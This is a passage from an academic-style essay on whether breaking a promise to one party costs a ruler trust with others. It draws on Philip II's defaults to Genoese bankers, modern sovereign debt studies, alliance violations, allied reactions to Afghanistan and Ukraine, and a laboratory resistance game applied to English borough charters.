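Drelichman and Voth argue that the way the Genoese lent enforced the boycott, even without a guild in charge of it. Of the 63 families that lent to Philip, 27 belonged to a network linked by joint loans, and these 27 provided 72% of the money. They also held one another's collateral and collected one another's debts. For example, when two bankers lent the king 80,000 ducats in 1569, half of the repayment was to come through six other Genoese bankers. If the two had later settled with the king on their own, the six could have kept that money.

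Philip tried to divide his lenders. In 1576 his officials negotiated with two of the largest, offering good terms on old debts in return for new loans. During the suspension that began in 1596, Ambrosio Spinola bargained for the whole group while also discussing a special deal for himself. Neither attempt produced a separate agreement. The settlement of 1577 covered 93% of the loans in default, and the small lenders who had taken no part in it later received the same terms.

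Loans from single families were slightly larger on average than joint ones, which suggests that families didn't join together only because some loans were too large for one of them. But the contracts show only that the bankers could have hurt a defector. Drelichman and Voth admit that nobody knows exactly what the Genoese were thinking when they kept the ban going.

### Two other accounts of the same default

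Conklin (1996), in *The Theory of Sovereign Debt and Spain under Philip II*, thinks that refusing credit alone would not have made Philip pay his Genoese bankers, and that he paid because they also refused to transfer his money to Flanders. They refused even when he could have paid in silver in advance. Unpaid Spanish troops mutinied and sacked Antwerp in November 1576, and Philip soon reopened negotiations.

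Drelichman and Voth reply that money kept reaching Flanders. German and Spanish bankers moved 2.1 million ducats there in the two years of the suspension, and the Crown carried another 400,000 itself. That comes to about 1.25 million a year, compared with 1.1 million a year in the four years before. Between May and August 1576 the king sent 300,000 écus for mutineers who were claiming 123,000. Drelichman and Voth blame the mutiny's disastrous outcome on the governor's death that March, which left nobody in Flanders with the authority to carry out the king's orders.

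Their figures are better documented than Conklin's, but their choice of years helps their argument. Transfers had averaged about 1.55 million in 1574 and 1575, when the war was most expensive, so the army was receiving roughly a fifth less than it had in those years. The two accounts also disagree about the baseline, which Conklin puts at well over two million a year, and about whether Philip exempted the Fugger. Conklin believes that in the end he did not, and if that is right, Hans Fugger's fear was well founded.

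Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2014), in *The strategy of Philip II against the Cortes in the 1575 crisis*, argue that the default was aimed less at the bankers than at Castile's cities, which voted on taxes in an assembly called the Cortes. The king had demanded that they pay 3.7 million ducats a year instead of 1.2 million, and they would not agree. The Genoese had financed much of their lending with money borrowed in Castile, so when the king stopped paying them, they stopped paying their own creditors. Credit dried up, and no trade fair took place at Medina del Campo until the spring of 1578. The cities finally agreed to double their contribution. Two weeks later Philip signed a settlement that he and the bankers had worked out nine months earlier.

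The timing fits this account well, though the king may simply have needed the new taxes to fund the bonds he used to repay the bankers. When the fairs froze, Castilian merchants who had never lent to the king lost their credit and sometimes their businesses. This happened because of a chain of unpaid bills, not because anyone had revised his opinion of Philip. A fall in lending to private firms after a modern default may have the same cause, in which case it is not a reputation spillover.

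### Whether the bankers trusted him less afterwards

The bankers lost an average of 38% of what Philip owed them in 1575, and about 20% after the default of 1596. Lenders generally stayed after the 1575 default and did not charge him more, which suggests that it had not exposed him as an opportunist. Bankers who had recently lent to him provided 91% of his loans in the seven years before the suspension and 89% in the seven years after it. The chance that a lender would stop lending to him for good was 3.8% before the suspension and 4.4% after. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley report that the usual interest rate stayed at 1% a month.

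One explanation is that the bankers had priced in the occasional bad year. Elsewhere Drelichman and Voth describe the defaults as "excusable", meaning they happened in hard times that nobody could have foreseen or written into a contract. In the terms of the earlier Bayes example, reliable kings would often have defaulted too, so a default was weak evidence of which sort of king Philip was. Conklin objects that Philip neither defaulted nor rescheduled his Genoese debts after the worst shock of his reign, the loss of the Armada, the fleet sent against England in 1588.

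A rise in revenue could also have hidden some distrust among lenders. Sales taxes brought in 1.1 million ducats in 1575 and settled at about 2.4 million after the default, and silver from the Americas was plentiful for several years, so Philip was suddenly a much safer borrower. If lenders would have cut their rate had he not defaulted, then leaving it unchanged was a penalty of sorts, and this cannot be ruled out from the contracts.

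A more important limit here is that Philip's reign includes no comparable test with a lender he had stopped needing. He settled with the Genoese because he could not do without them. That settlement shows that lenders he still needed could make him pay most of what he owed.

### What later lenders charge

Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) studied three centuries of government borrowing and found that lenders considered a borrower's past. Drelichman and Voth report that investors' handbooks focused on repayment records, not on whether anyone could punish a defaulter with trade sanctions. Governments that kept paying in the 1930s were mainly worried about future credit. Tomz argued that investors distinguish among states that pay even in hard times, states that pay only in good times, and states that default even when they could pay. A default therefore damages a state's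 reputation most when its circumstances do not excuse it.

This is good evidence that reputation matters among lenders, and in that respect it fits the hidden-type models. But the handbooks recorded debts, so they showed investors how a state had treated people like them. The investors Tomz studied could just as well have been judging states by a partial reputation confined to loans.

Countries that imposed larger losses on their creditors, known as haircuts, later paid higher interest on their bonds and took longer to return to the market. Cruces and Trebesch (2013) found this in *Sovereign Defaults: The Price of Haircuts*, which covers 180 restructurings of debt to foreign banks and bondholders by 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. Amador and Phelan point out that this is surprising, because a country that has cancelled more of its debt has less left to repay and ought to be a safer borrower.

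In their model of partial default, the higher rates result from lost reputation. But countries may impose the largest losses when their prospects are worst, and investors may be charging for those prospects instead. Under either explanation, the people who buy a defaulter's next bonds are in much the same position as those who held the last ones, and some are the same people. The finding therefore shows that defaulters pay more to borrow, but not that anyone outside the bond market penalizes them.

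### Paying some creditors and not others

A better test is a government that defaults on one class of creditor while another class watches. *Is to forgive to forget?* (Marchesi, Masi and Bomprezzi, 2023) compares restructurings of debts to private creditors with those of debts to official creditors, mainly other governments. It tracks credit ratings and bond spreads, the extra interest a country pays compared with a safe borrower. After a final restructuring with private creditors, ratings were lower and spreads higher for up to seven years, and the damage was greater when creditors lost a larger share of what they were owed. After a restructuring with official creditors, ratings were higher and spreads lower.

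Marchesi and Masi (2020) had already found a similar difference in an index of creditworthiness published by the magazine *Institutional Investor*. They used the synthetic control method, which compares each defaulter with a weighted mixture of other countries that had been following the same path. Countries that restructured official debts did no worse than their comparisons and may have done better. Marchesi and Masi concluded that the difference might encourage governments to default selectively.

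On average, bond investors were not alarmed when a government failed to pay another government, as they should have been if default revealed its character to everyone. This is the strongest statistical evidence against a fully general reputation, but it doesn't rule out a spillover, because debt relief makes a country safer at the same time as default makes it less trusted. Suppose that relief from official creditors cuts the risk of a bond default from 10% to 6%, and that distrust adds 2 points. The risk would still drop to 8%, so spreads would fall even though bond investors trusted the government less. Spreads rose after relief from private creditors, which also reduces a country's debts, so distrust must be much weaker in the official case or the relief much larger.

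Governments treat some creditors better than others when they default. *The Seniority Structure of Sovereign Debt* (Schlegl, Trebesch and Wright, 2019) uses data on missed payments and haircuts to work out whom governments pay first. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank come at the top. Private lenders generally come ahead of other governments, contrary to the usual belief that states put their official creditors first. If a government expected to lose every creditor's trust by defaulting on any one of them, it would have much less reason to favor some over others.

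A default on one creditor can even help the others. Suppose a country can raise 100 this year and owes 80 to bondholders and 60 to foreign governments. If it stops paying the governments, it can pay the bondholders in full. If it saves only 10 by defaulting on one small group, it still owes 130 and will have to default on someone else. The rating agency Moody's found this second pattern in a study of 30 distressed bond exchanges by 22 countries since 1997. When the first exchange was small compared with total debt, more exchanges of private or official debt followed, even if the first group had taken heavy losses. Creditors who escape a small default therefore have reason to worry, whatever they think of the government's honesty.

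### Defaults that other lenders never hear about

Bond investors may also have ignored some defaults on official loans because they did not know about them. In *Hidden Defaults*, Horn, Reinhart and Trebesch (2022) searched official announcements, press reports and other researchers' data for restructurings of loans from Chinese state-owned lenders. They counted 71 since 2008, compared with 21 restructurings of bonds and bank loans owed to private creditors. They consider this a minimum, since about half of China's lending was missing from the standard international statistics.

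The main Chinese lenders require borrowers to keep loans confidential, and rating agencies do not treat these loans as part of a country's record. Some contracts also require the borrower to pay project revenues into an account in China. If the borrower misses a payment, the lender can take the money from that account, so no arrears appear and the default is hard to see. Horn, Parks and colleagues describe other cases in *Debt Distress on China's Belt and Road*, where new rescue loans let a country postpone or avoid default.

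In Kletzer and Wright's model, the first lender wants everyone to know of his claim, because others avoid the borrower only if they know he is still owed money. A lender who hides his claim loses that protection and has to rely on something else, such as cash in an account he controls. Chinese lenders seem to have done this. It may suit a lender with enough collateral, but other creditors are then lending to countries whose records they cannot see.

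Investors' ignorance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between private and official defaults. The Paris Club, a group of mostly rich creditor governments, has restructured debts far more openly, and Horn and colleagues could draw on a record of 460 of its agreements since 1956. Bond investors could have learned about many of these agreements. They seldom penalised the debtor, which suggests they thought a government's dealings with other governments had little to do with them.

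### Firms, trade and foreign investors

Private companies in a defaulting country have broken no promise, yet foreign lenders often lend them less. In *Sovereign Debt Crises and Credit to the Private Sector*, Arteta and Hale (2008) found that foreign credit to firms in emerging markets fell by more than 20% during debt negotiations and stayed low for over two years after an agreement, even after they controlled for a range of economic conditions.

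This is a large effect on people outside the dispute, but it need not come from distrust of the government's word. A default can cause a recession that makes firms riskier, or it can ruin the banks that lend to them, as in Castile. Where distrust is involved, lenders probably fear that a government short of money will tax firms heavily or stop them from sending dollars abroad. That distrust would be a true spillover, but it would deter a ruler only to the extent that he cares about the firms, because they suffer most of the loss.

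The evidence from trade is similar. Rose's *One Reason Countries Pay their Debts* (2005) used fifty years of data on trade between pairs of countries and found that trade between a debtor and its creditors fell by about 8% a year for around fifteen years after a debt renegotiation. If creditor countries were punishing the defaulter, trade with them should have fallen more than trade with others. Martinez and Sandleris's *Is It Punishment?* (2011) found that trade fell after defaults, but not especially with the countries that had lost money. A general loss of trust could explain this, but so could the defaulting country having become too poor to buy imports.

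Nationality seems to matter more for direct investment, in which foreign firms build or buy businesses. Fuentes and Saravia (2010), in *Sovereign Defaulters*, separated this investment by country of origin and found that after a default, less came from the countries whose creditors it had hurt.

*The Shield of Nationality* (Wellhausen 2015) gives the fullest account of why nationality might matter. When a government breaks a contract with one foreign firm, for instance by seizing its property or cancelling its licence, other firms from the same country tend to protest and may withhold investment. They depend on the same home government, treaties and diplomatic relations, so they see the breach as a threat to themselves. Firms from elsewhere often see no such threat, and some may gain from a competitor's trouble. A government that hosts firms from many countries can therefore break contracts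 more freely than one that relies on investors from a few. Wellhausen supported this with cross-country data on investment disputes and interviews in Eastern Europe.

For the ruler with ten counterparts, the prospect of losing two useful ones was enough to protect the tenth. If the ten are foreign firms and only the victim's compatriots would leave, the tenth is safe when at least two of the others share its nationality, whether or not it is useful itself. A firm with nothing more to invest can therefore be safe if many of its compatriots have invested in the country, but it has no protection if none have.

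Wellhausen's work is the best support for partial reputation in the research on money, because it answers the complaint that the theory can explain anything. Wellhausen specified in advance that shared nationality makes one investor's case like another's, and researchers can observe nationality without asking investors how they feel. The work also shows that a partial reputation can protect a party the government doesn't need, provided that the government still needs others in the same group.

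This evidence is less decisive against the view that onlookers must organise. Compatriots share an embassy and often a chamber of commerce, which can bring them together much as a trading office brought together the Germans in Bruges. Firms of one nationality may react because they have learned about their own risk, because somebody has coordinated them, or both. Governments also choose whose contracts to break. If they pick firms with few compatriots, or firms whose compatriots were leaving anyway, the reactions researchers observe will be milder than the ones governments avoided.

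### Separating the default from the crisis

Most defaults happen when something else has already gone wrong. Revenue had been below its trend for several years before each of Philip's defaults. A modern government may stop paying after a war, a banking collapse or a fall in the price of its main export, any of which would frighten investors even if the government paid every creditor in full.

Suppose a country's spread rises from 4% to 9% around a default, while a similar country in the same slump keeps paying and its spread rises from 4% to 8%. The default then accounts for only 1 of the 5 percentage points. Researchers use methods like synthetic control to find that second country. They can match what they measure, such as growth and debt, but investors and ministers may know something that the statistics omit. If the government defaulted because it expected worse years ahead, part of the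 remaining point is due to that outlook rather than to the default.

Comparing investors of different nationalities in the same country avoids much of this problem. A slump affects German and Japanese investors alike, so if only the Germans leave after a breach against a German firm, the slump is probably not the reason. The work on nationality is therefore better evidence of spillover than a rise in borrowing costs, even though the rise may be larger. Comparisons between private and official defaults are less reliable, since a country may turn to different creditors in different kinds of crisis.

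### What this means for the three views

The evidence is weakest for the strict form of the general view. Governments routinely choose which creditors to pay, and bond investors seem to forgive defaults on debts owed to other governments. A weaker version is still plausible, because the lenders Tomz studied did judge borrowers by their records, and firms that had borrowed nothing on the government's behalf lost credit after it defaulted. But those records were mostly about debts, and there are other possible explanations for the firms' losses.

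Most of the evidence fits partial reputation, the idea that a breach affects trust only in similar cases. This evidence includes the Fuggers' refusal to lend and the behaviour of firms whose compatriots had suffered a breach. The range of similar cases is sometimes narrow, and the type of creditor or the investor's nationality seems to define it better than a broad category such as foreigners.

Organisation helps creditors who have lost money themselves. The Genoese held out for two years against a king who was trying to divide them. But the Fugger also refused to lend, although they were outside the Genoese network and had the most to gain from breaking the ban. Onlookers can therefore react without belonging to the victims' organisation, at least when they fear the same treatment.

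None of this research isolates defaults on creditors the state no longer needed. Philip needed the Genoese, and a poor country that defaults on a foreign government may still want that government's aid or diplomatic support. Wellhausen's comparison is the closest substitute, but the investors in it are protected by compatriots whose investment the state still wants.

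## Whether other allies react to a broken alliance

*International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck, 2019) compares an alliance to a loan, because a state must commit itself before it knows whether its partner will keep the promise. Alliances have no interest rate to show how much others trust a state, so researchers look at who signs new treaties with a state that has broken one, and on what terms. The state never broke a promise to most of these possible partners, so their choices are better evidence of how onlookers react than a defaulter's later borrowing costs.

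### Whether other states still sign

Earlier statistical work on reputation had mostly studied crises. In *The Costs of Reneging*, Gibler (2008) studied alliances, in which each party publicly promises what it will do, so others can compare its conduct with its promise. Gibler found that leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form new ones, and that a leader's record affected the state's involvement in disputes.

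Gibler measured whether the current leader had broken an alliance, so a successor started with a clean record. Narang and LeVeck object that alliances usually outlast the leaders who sign them, and that a nation's reputation is unlikely to reset at every election. Both may be partly right. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that a non-democratic state was nearly four times as likely to break an alliance opportunistically after a new leader with different supporters took over, while a change of leader made no difference in democracies. Allies therefore have more reason to judge a non-democratic state by its current leader than they do a democracy.

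In *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012) treated reputation as belonging to the state and gave older violations less weight. Using a database of alliance treaties from 1816 to 2000, they found that a record of keeping agreements significantly raised a state's chance of joining future alliances.

Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, doubted that states suffer much of a penalty for violating alliances. They studied 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. Of the 18 that had been responsible for a violation, 17 (94%) formed new alliances after 1949, compared with 31 of the 42 (74%) with clean records. Gibler's argument implies only that violators should find fewer allies, not that almost no violator should find one, as Kimball and Alatassi thought, and signing one treaty in half a century is an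 easy test. But it is still awkward for Gibler that violators did better than the rest. Power may explain this, since major powers break their promises more often and are also the allies that other states most want.

Most of these violations did not involve deserting an ally under attack. Of the 66 broken alliances in Kimball and Alatassi's data, only 15 were broken in wartime. The coding that Narang and LeVeck use also counts it as a violation when a state declares an alliance over on its own or breaks off diplomatic relations. A government can do either without being afraid to fight, so these records are better evidence of trustworthiness than of resolve.

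### Signing on different terms

Breaking an alliance can affect the terms of a state's later alliances as well as its chance of forming them. Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, studied alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. When a prospective member had violated an earlier alliance, the new treaty tended to define more precisely when its obligations applied, tie military help to other issues, or set up joint institutions. This happened mainly between states of similar power. A major power may not need such safeguards from a minor power, which cannot insist on them itself.

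Leppo (2025), in *Crafting Commitment*, found that defence pacts signed since the Second World War were more precise when the stronger partner was more reliable, up to a point. Weak states therefore tended to get the vaguest promises from the strong allies they had most reason to doubt. However, Leppo's measure of reliability includes political stability and other traits as well as keeping promises. A weak state can sometimes get a firmer commitment by making concessions. The Philippines got one from the United States in 1951, partly by dropping its demand for larger reparations from Japan.

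Narang and LeVeck asked why any state would sign an alliance with an unreliable partner. They counted each state's past violations, using 71 that occurred between 1919 and 1989, and followed new alliances until 2001. When a state entered a new alliance, each of its past violations made the alliance about 4% more likely to have three or more members instead of two.

An unreliable member is less dangerous in a larger pact. If a state's only ally would come to its aid half the time, the state has a 50% chance of fighting alone. If it also had two allies who would each come 80% of the time, that chance would fall to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. Without the unreliable ally it would be 4%, so that ally is still worth having. This works only if the three do not all fail in the same crises. Narang and LeVeck found that members' violations coincided less in large pacts than in two-member ones, and that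 the less reliable members tended to bring more military power.

States also seem to sign extra treaties as insurance against unreliable allies. A state had about 5% more two-member alliances for each additional violation on its least reliable ally's record. Narang and LeVeck advise caution about this result, because a state with many allies is more likely to have an unreliable one.

Breaking an alliance has small effects on how other allies react. Adding past violations to a model of who enters a large pact raised the share of variation it explained by one percentage point, to about 30%. A ruler who breaks an alliance can expect others to be more careful with him, but he can still find allies.

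### Violations in hard times

LeVeck and Narang (2017) argued in *How International Reputation Matters* that a violation is informative only if reliable states would have been unlikely to commit it. When many states are breaking their alliances at once, others can learn little about a state from its violation. LeVeck and Narang found that states were more likely to ally with a state that had broken its word in such "harder times" than with one that had done so when few others did.

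In the earlier Bayes example, a breach cut onlookers' trust from 60% to about 13%. But if, in a general crisis, reliable rulers commit the same breach 40% of the time and opportunists 60% of the time, trust falls only from 60% to 50%.

The usefulness of the abandoned ally should matter in the same way, but these measures of reputation do not include it. Research by Leeds and Savun, summarised by Kimball and Alatassi, suggests that it often matters to the state breaking the alliance. The rate of opportunistic violation rose by 128% when a member formed an alliance with a new outside partner and by 152% when a member's military power changed. The medieval kings similarly turned on old lenders after finding new ones. But the new alliance may not be what causes the violation, since a state that already means to leave may look for a new ally first. Leeds also found that between 1816 and 1944 major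 powers were likely to break promises to minor powers, while minor powers usually kept theirs to major ones.

If strong states often drop weak or replaceable allies, such a breach is poor evidence that a particular state is less reliable than others. The average effects that Gibler and others report may therefore overstate what a ruler loses by abandoning an ally he no longer needs. They could also understate this loss because of how violations come about.

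### Choosing which promises to make and break

States choose which alliances they sign, so a clean record may reflect caution more than honesty. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) argue in *Careful Commitments* that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking commitments, and therefore sign limited ones they expect to keep. A state that promises little can have a better record than one that promises a lot and usually delivers.

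Attackers have reason to pick victims whose allies look unreliable. Suppose that 80 of 100 alliances are firm, with a 95% chance that the ally will fight, and 20 are shaky, with a 40% chance. If all 100 were tested, allies would fight 84% of the time. If attackers test ten of each kind, allies will fight only about 68% of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell found that states kept their alliance commitments in 74.5% of the wars where those commitments applied. Alliances as a whole are probably more reliable than that, since the firmest ones may deter attack and so never be counted.

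A state may have no violations because it has fought for its allies every time or because its commitments have never been tested. Narang and LeVeck acknowledge that their count of violations may not distinguish between these cases. They try to correct for this by accounting for each state's power and number of alliances.

Narang and LeVeck found that, among states with at least one two-member alliance, each past alliance violation by a state was associated with about 0.4 more such alliances, even after controlling for military power and other factors. This is more likely because states that sign many treaties have more to break than because breaking treaties attracts allies. When Narang and LeVeck compared each state with itself in other years, the association fell by half and could have been due to chance.

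Rulers also choose when to break a promise. Suppose a ruler has ten opportunities to abandon an ally. In the first five he would lose a fifth of his other alliances, and in the second five almost none. If he breaks his promise only in the second five, a researcher will see five violations with hardly any penalty, even though fear for his reputation stopped him the other five times. The same problem arises with governments that choose whose contracts to break, and better statistics on the breaches that occurred cannot solve it.

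### What foreigners thought after Kabul fell

A survey experiment avoids part of this problem because the researcher randomly assigns who reads about a breach. Leppo surveyed South Koreans about allies of varying reliability. Those asked about an unreliable ally trusted the agreement less and wanted less military integration with it. This shows how people treat an ally they know is unreliable, but not whether they would consider an ally unreliable after it abandoned someone else.

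The United States supported the Afghan government for twenty years without a formal alliance, then withdrew its troops in 2021. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, as the troops were leaving. *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers* (Myrick and Marble, 2026) describes experiments by Kim, Byun and Ko on how the withdrawal affected confidence in American promises elsewhere. Reminding South Koreans of the withdrawal did not make them doubt the American commitment to their own country. Those who also read that it might free American forces for East Asia became more confident in that commitment. Americans in the same research expected their country's credibility in East Asia to suffer, much as the leaders Mercer studied worried about reputations that were not in danger.

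The extra confidence does not necessarily mean that South Koreans thought better of America's character. Suppose they had believed there was an 80% chance that the United States would be willing to defend them and a 75% chance that it would have the forces available, or 60% overall. If the withdrawal cut the first figure to 70% and raised the second to 95%, they would now expect help 66.5% of the time, even though they trusted the United States less. The reminder on its own gave them no offsetting reason for confidence, so its lack of effect is better evidence that trust held up. Even that comparison may miss an effect, because the South Koreans who got no reminder had probably seen the news from Kabul too.

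In Greif's model, a city that robs some merchants needs the others more. Here, an ally becomes safer because its protector has fewer allies to protect. In both cases, someone who knows about the breach and fully understands it may still have reason to stay.

Myrick and Marble found a worse reaction in Gallup interviews with 17,258 people in 24 countries, conducted in the thirty days before or after Kabul fell. In their preferred estimate, approval of American leadership dropped by 4.7 percentage points, about a third of the 12 points it had gained when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump that January. Approval of Russian and Chinese leadership did not rise.

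The study recorded reactions to the real event, which the experiments cannot do, but it measured approval rather than trust in American promises. People may have thought the evacuation was incompetent without seeing it as a betrayal, and foreign publics had largely supported the decision to leave. Only three of the 24 countries, Lithuania, North Macedonia and Turkey, belonged to NATO. The fall in approval is therefore weak evidence of whether America's closest allies expected to be abandoned next.

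Officials in allied countries seem to have drawn a narrow lesson when America withdrew from Afghanistan. According to Good Authority, a political science site, German policymakers criticised the speed of the withdrawal but did not conclude that America eventually abandons its partners. The British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament that none of Britain's partners had any appetite for staying, and governments that had wanted to leave themselves could hardly treat the withdrawal as a betrayal.

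### Taiwan and the talks over Ukraine

In early 2025 the United States negotiated with Russia about ending the war in Ukraine, without Ukraine taking part. Taiwan had reason to pay attention because, like Ukraine, it depends on American help against a much larger neighbour and has no treaty that guarantees that help.

The Diplomat's *How Russia-US Talks on Ukraine Shake Taiwanese Confidence in America’s Commitment* (2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 1,285 Taiwanese adults. In the survey, 43% expected the United States to send troops if China attacked, down from about 55% a year earlier. Among those who strongly agreed that the Russia-US talks harmed Ukraine's sovereignty, 35% expected American troops, compared with 55% of those who strongly disagreed.

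This is what one would expect if people in Taiwan saw Ukraine's case as similar to their own. But the survey was not an experiment, and people who already distrusted the United States may have taken a more negative view of the talks. Trump, who had himself questioned American commitments abroad, also returned to office between the two surveys, so some of the fall may have had nothing to do with Ukraine.

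The doubts persisted in April 2026, when The Star's *Trump effect?* (2026) reported a poll in which 57% of Taiwanese did not believe the United States would send troops, and fewer than a quarter believed it would help militarily. A different organisation ran this poll, so the figures do not show how much confidence had changed since the year before.

Treaty allies have doubts as well. Asia Business Daily's *"America First" Policy Under Trump Administration Fuels Distrust* describes a Japanese newspaper survey from early 2025 in which 77% of respondents did not think the United States would protect Japan in an emergency. Brookings' *The Trump effect on public attitudes toward America* finds that trust in American help has declined in both South Korea and Taiwan but remains higher in South Korea, perhaps because South Korea has a treaty. The difference could mean that South Koreans see Ukraine's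 position as unlike theirs, or only that they trusted the United States more to begin with. Trump had also threatened to withdraw American troops from South Korea, so the decline there may be a response to that threat rather than to what happened to Ukraine.

### What worried allies do

Allies' opinion of a ruler restrains him only if it leads them to act in ways he dislikes. DW, the German broadcaster, reported that after Washington turned against Ukraine, European leaders considered strengthening their own armies and increasing their support for Kyiv. The Japanese and South Korean governments largely kept quiet because they feared attracting the attention of a president they depended on. CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, argues in a policy brief that American unpredictability has sped up Japan's existing shift towards higher defence spending, while the threat from North Korea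 limits how South Korea can respond.

Higher arms spending by allies is a sign of distrust, but it may not harm the ruler who broke the promise. If he has been asking them to pay more for their own defence, they are doing what he wanted, though out of fear. The Diplomat notes that some American defence officials thought Taiwan should spend 10% of its national income on defence, about four times its 2025 budget. The harm to the United States would come later, if better-armed allies followed its lead less often or closed its bases.

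A frightened ally with nowhere else to go may also respond to a breach by offering more. In the same weeks as the Ukraine talks, Taiwan's main chipmaker, TSMC, announced that it would invest $100 billion in factories in Arizona, which many saw as an effort to strengthen ties with the United States. The company had commercial reasons too, so this is weak evidence of how Taiwan responded to the talks.

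### How far distrust spreads among allies

The treaty studies show that a broken alliance matters to states other than the abandoned ally. But this doesn't establish a general reputation for keeping promises, because broken alliances and new ones are promises of the same kind. To test for one, researchers would need to find out whether states that abandon allies also pay more to borrow, or whether states that default on loans find fewer allies.

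Even among security partners, distrust seems to depend on the case. Other states made allowances for violations in hard times, and South Koreans did not take Afghanistan as a guide to their own future. Taiwan's reaction to the Ukraine talks also fits this pattern, though less certainly. This evidence favours partial reputation, but the South Koreans who gained confidence were thinking about where American forces would go, which can be explained without any theory of reputation.

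The allies most like an abandoned minor ally are other minor allies, and they are often the least able to punish a great power. Suppose three of the ruler's nine useful counterparts are minor allies, together worth 270 to him. If they react to a breach against the tenth by giving him 20% less, he loses 54 of the 100 he gained and is still 46 ahead. They would have to give him just over 37% less to deter him. They could do that easily if they had another protector to turn to, but Mattes's findings suggest that minor powers seldom have the bargaining strength even to demand a more precise treaty.

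## Whether other subjects react to a broken charter

Unlike a minor ally, which can look for another protector, subjects usually stay under the ruler who broke his word. They can punish him only by refusing taxes or obedience, or by rebelling, and few groups can do that alone. When a ruler revokes or rewrites a charter, the document that grants a town or colony its rights, the outcome therefore depends on whether subjects whose own rights he has left alone join the resistance, and he may be paying them to stay out of it.

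### Two groups of subjects

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A sovereign faces two groups, A and B, and can violate the rights of either or both. Each group then decides whether to resist. A group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join.

In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) tested a version of the model in the laboratory, and the payoffs below come from that version. A group that the sovereign robs loses 6, but he gains only 3, because the robbery destroys the rest. He can also rob A alone and give B 1 of the 3. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds.

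| If nobody resists | Group A | Group B | Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| He robs neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He robs both | −6 | −6 | +6 |
| He robs A and pays B | −6 | +1 | +2 |

If both groups resist, the attack fails and each loses only 1. Robbing both is therefore risky for the sovereign, since each group would rather lose 1 than 6 and will resist if it expects the other to. Robbing A and paying B is much safer. B would end up 2 worse off by resisting, so it does not resist. A expects this and does not resist either, because resisting alone would fail and lose it another 1.

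If the same three parties meet repeatedly, at least two outcomes are possible. In one, the sovereign robs A every period, B takes its 1, and nobody resists. In the other, each group resists any attack on either group as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever stands aside, they stop defending each other, and the sovereign robs both from then on. Standing aside when A is attacked would therefore save B 2 today but lose it 6 in every later period, so B resists if its discount factor is at least 0.25. A sovereign who foresees this leaves both groups alone.

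If the discount factor is above 0.4, the ruler cannot persuade B to stand aside by offering B a larger share of what he takes from A. At a discount factor of 0.5, for example, even if he gave B the full 3 he takes from A, B would gain only 4 today by standing aside, while the later losses would be worth 6.

In this model, B defends A because it will want A's help later, not because it learns anything about the sovereign's character. A group that is useless to the sovereign can therefore still be safe if other subjects need it. But if A were too weak to help anyone, B could let the sovereign rob A and lose nothing. Myerson's court can protect even a useless captain, because many others are left to act for him.

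### What a written charter adds

B also has to believe that A will resist. With a discount factor of 0.3, and assuming a failed attempt ends their cooperation, B should join only if it thinks A is at least 64% likely to resist. If the sovereign imposes an unusual levy on A, and B thinks A's members are as likely to pay it as to fight it, B stays out. If a charter plainly forbids such levies, B might put the chance of A resisting at 90% and join.

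Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can punish violations together only if they share a standard of what deserves punishment. They think an institution can supply that standard only if it has qualities such as stability, openness, universality and clarity. A charter granted to a single town is hardly universal, even if it is clear and public. It lists that town's privileges, so other towns have no particular reason to treat the loss of those privileges as their own concern.

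### Buying acquiescence in the laboratory

Cason and Mui ran the repeated game with 378 people in groups of three, each with one leader and two "responders". The instructions used neutral labels and did not mention robbery or resistance. In one version, the roll of an eight-sided die after each period gave the group a 7 in 8 chance of continuing. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.875, far above the 0.25 that mutual defence requires.

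When the players could not communicate, leaders still robbed one responder and paid the other at least half the time. In the first ten periods, joint resistance defeated 69% of attempts to rob both responders, and after that 95.5% of attacks targeted only one. Mutual defence was possible in theory, but many groups never achieved it.

One reason responders accepted the bribe is that leaders usually turned on those who refused it. Cason and Mui looked at eight-period games in which the leader attacked in at least six periods. In nine of these games, the paid responder resisted alone in the first period, and in eight of those nine the leader then made that person the victim. An onlooker who defends a victim may therefore become the next one. When Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels so that leaders could not tell who had resisted, paid responders resisted significantly more often.

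Resistance could also help end the leader's attacks. In 30 of the eight-period games the leader attacked at least once but eventually stopped, and in 26 of these a paid responder had resisted. Part of this pattern may come from groups that happened to contain two people willing to resist.

Attacks became substantially less common when responders could tell each other, without the leader seeing, whether they intended to resist. Although these messages were not binding, they helped responders coordinate resistance more reliably than the record of who had resisted before.

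### The English boroughs, 1681 to 1688

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which James II lost his throne. During the reign of James's brother, Charles II, the Whigs had tried to exclude James, a Catholic, from the succession, and the Tories had defended his right to it. Many Whigs held power in the boroughs, chartered towns whose governing bodies often influenced or controlled the choice of members of Parliament.

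Charles attacked the charters in court through quo warranto, a procedure that required a town to prove its right to the powers it used. He won judgment against London in 1683. According to Bibliomania, a reference site, 50 other boroughs surrendered their charters, willingly or under pressure. In his diary entry for 18th June 1683, John Evelyn describes London's mayor, sheriffs and aldermen submitting to the king on their knees.

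The Tories had good reason not to object, since they gained local offices. *The English boroughs and the King's government* (Pickavance, 1976) describes a total transfer of power from Whigs to Tories in Charles's last four years, with the remodelling of the boroughs at its centre. Still, describing the Tories as a single group B is a simplification. Krais (2024) warns against treating London's Tories as a coherent group, since a man might back the Crown on one issue and not on another.

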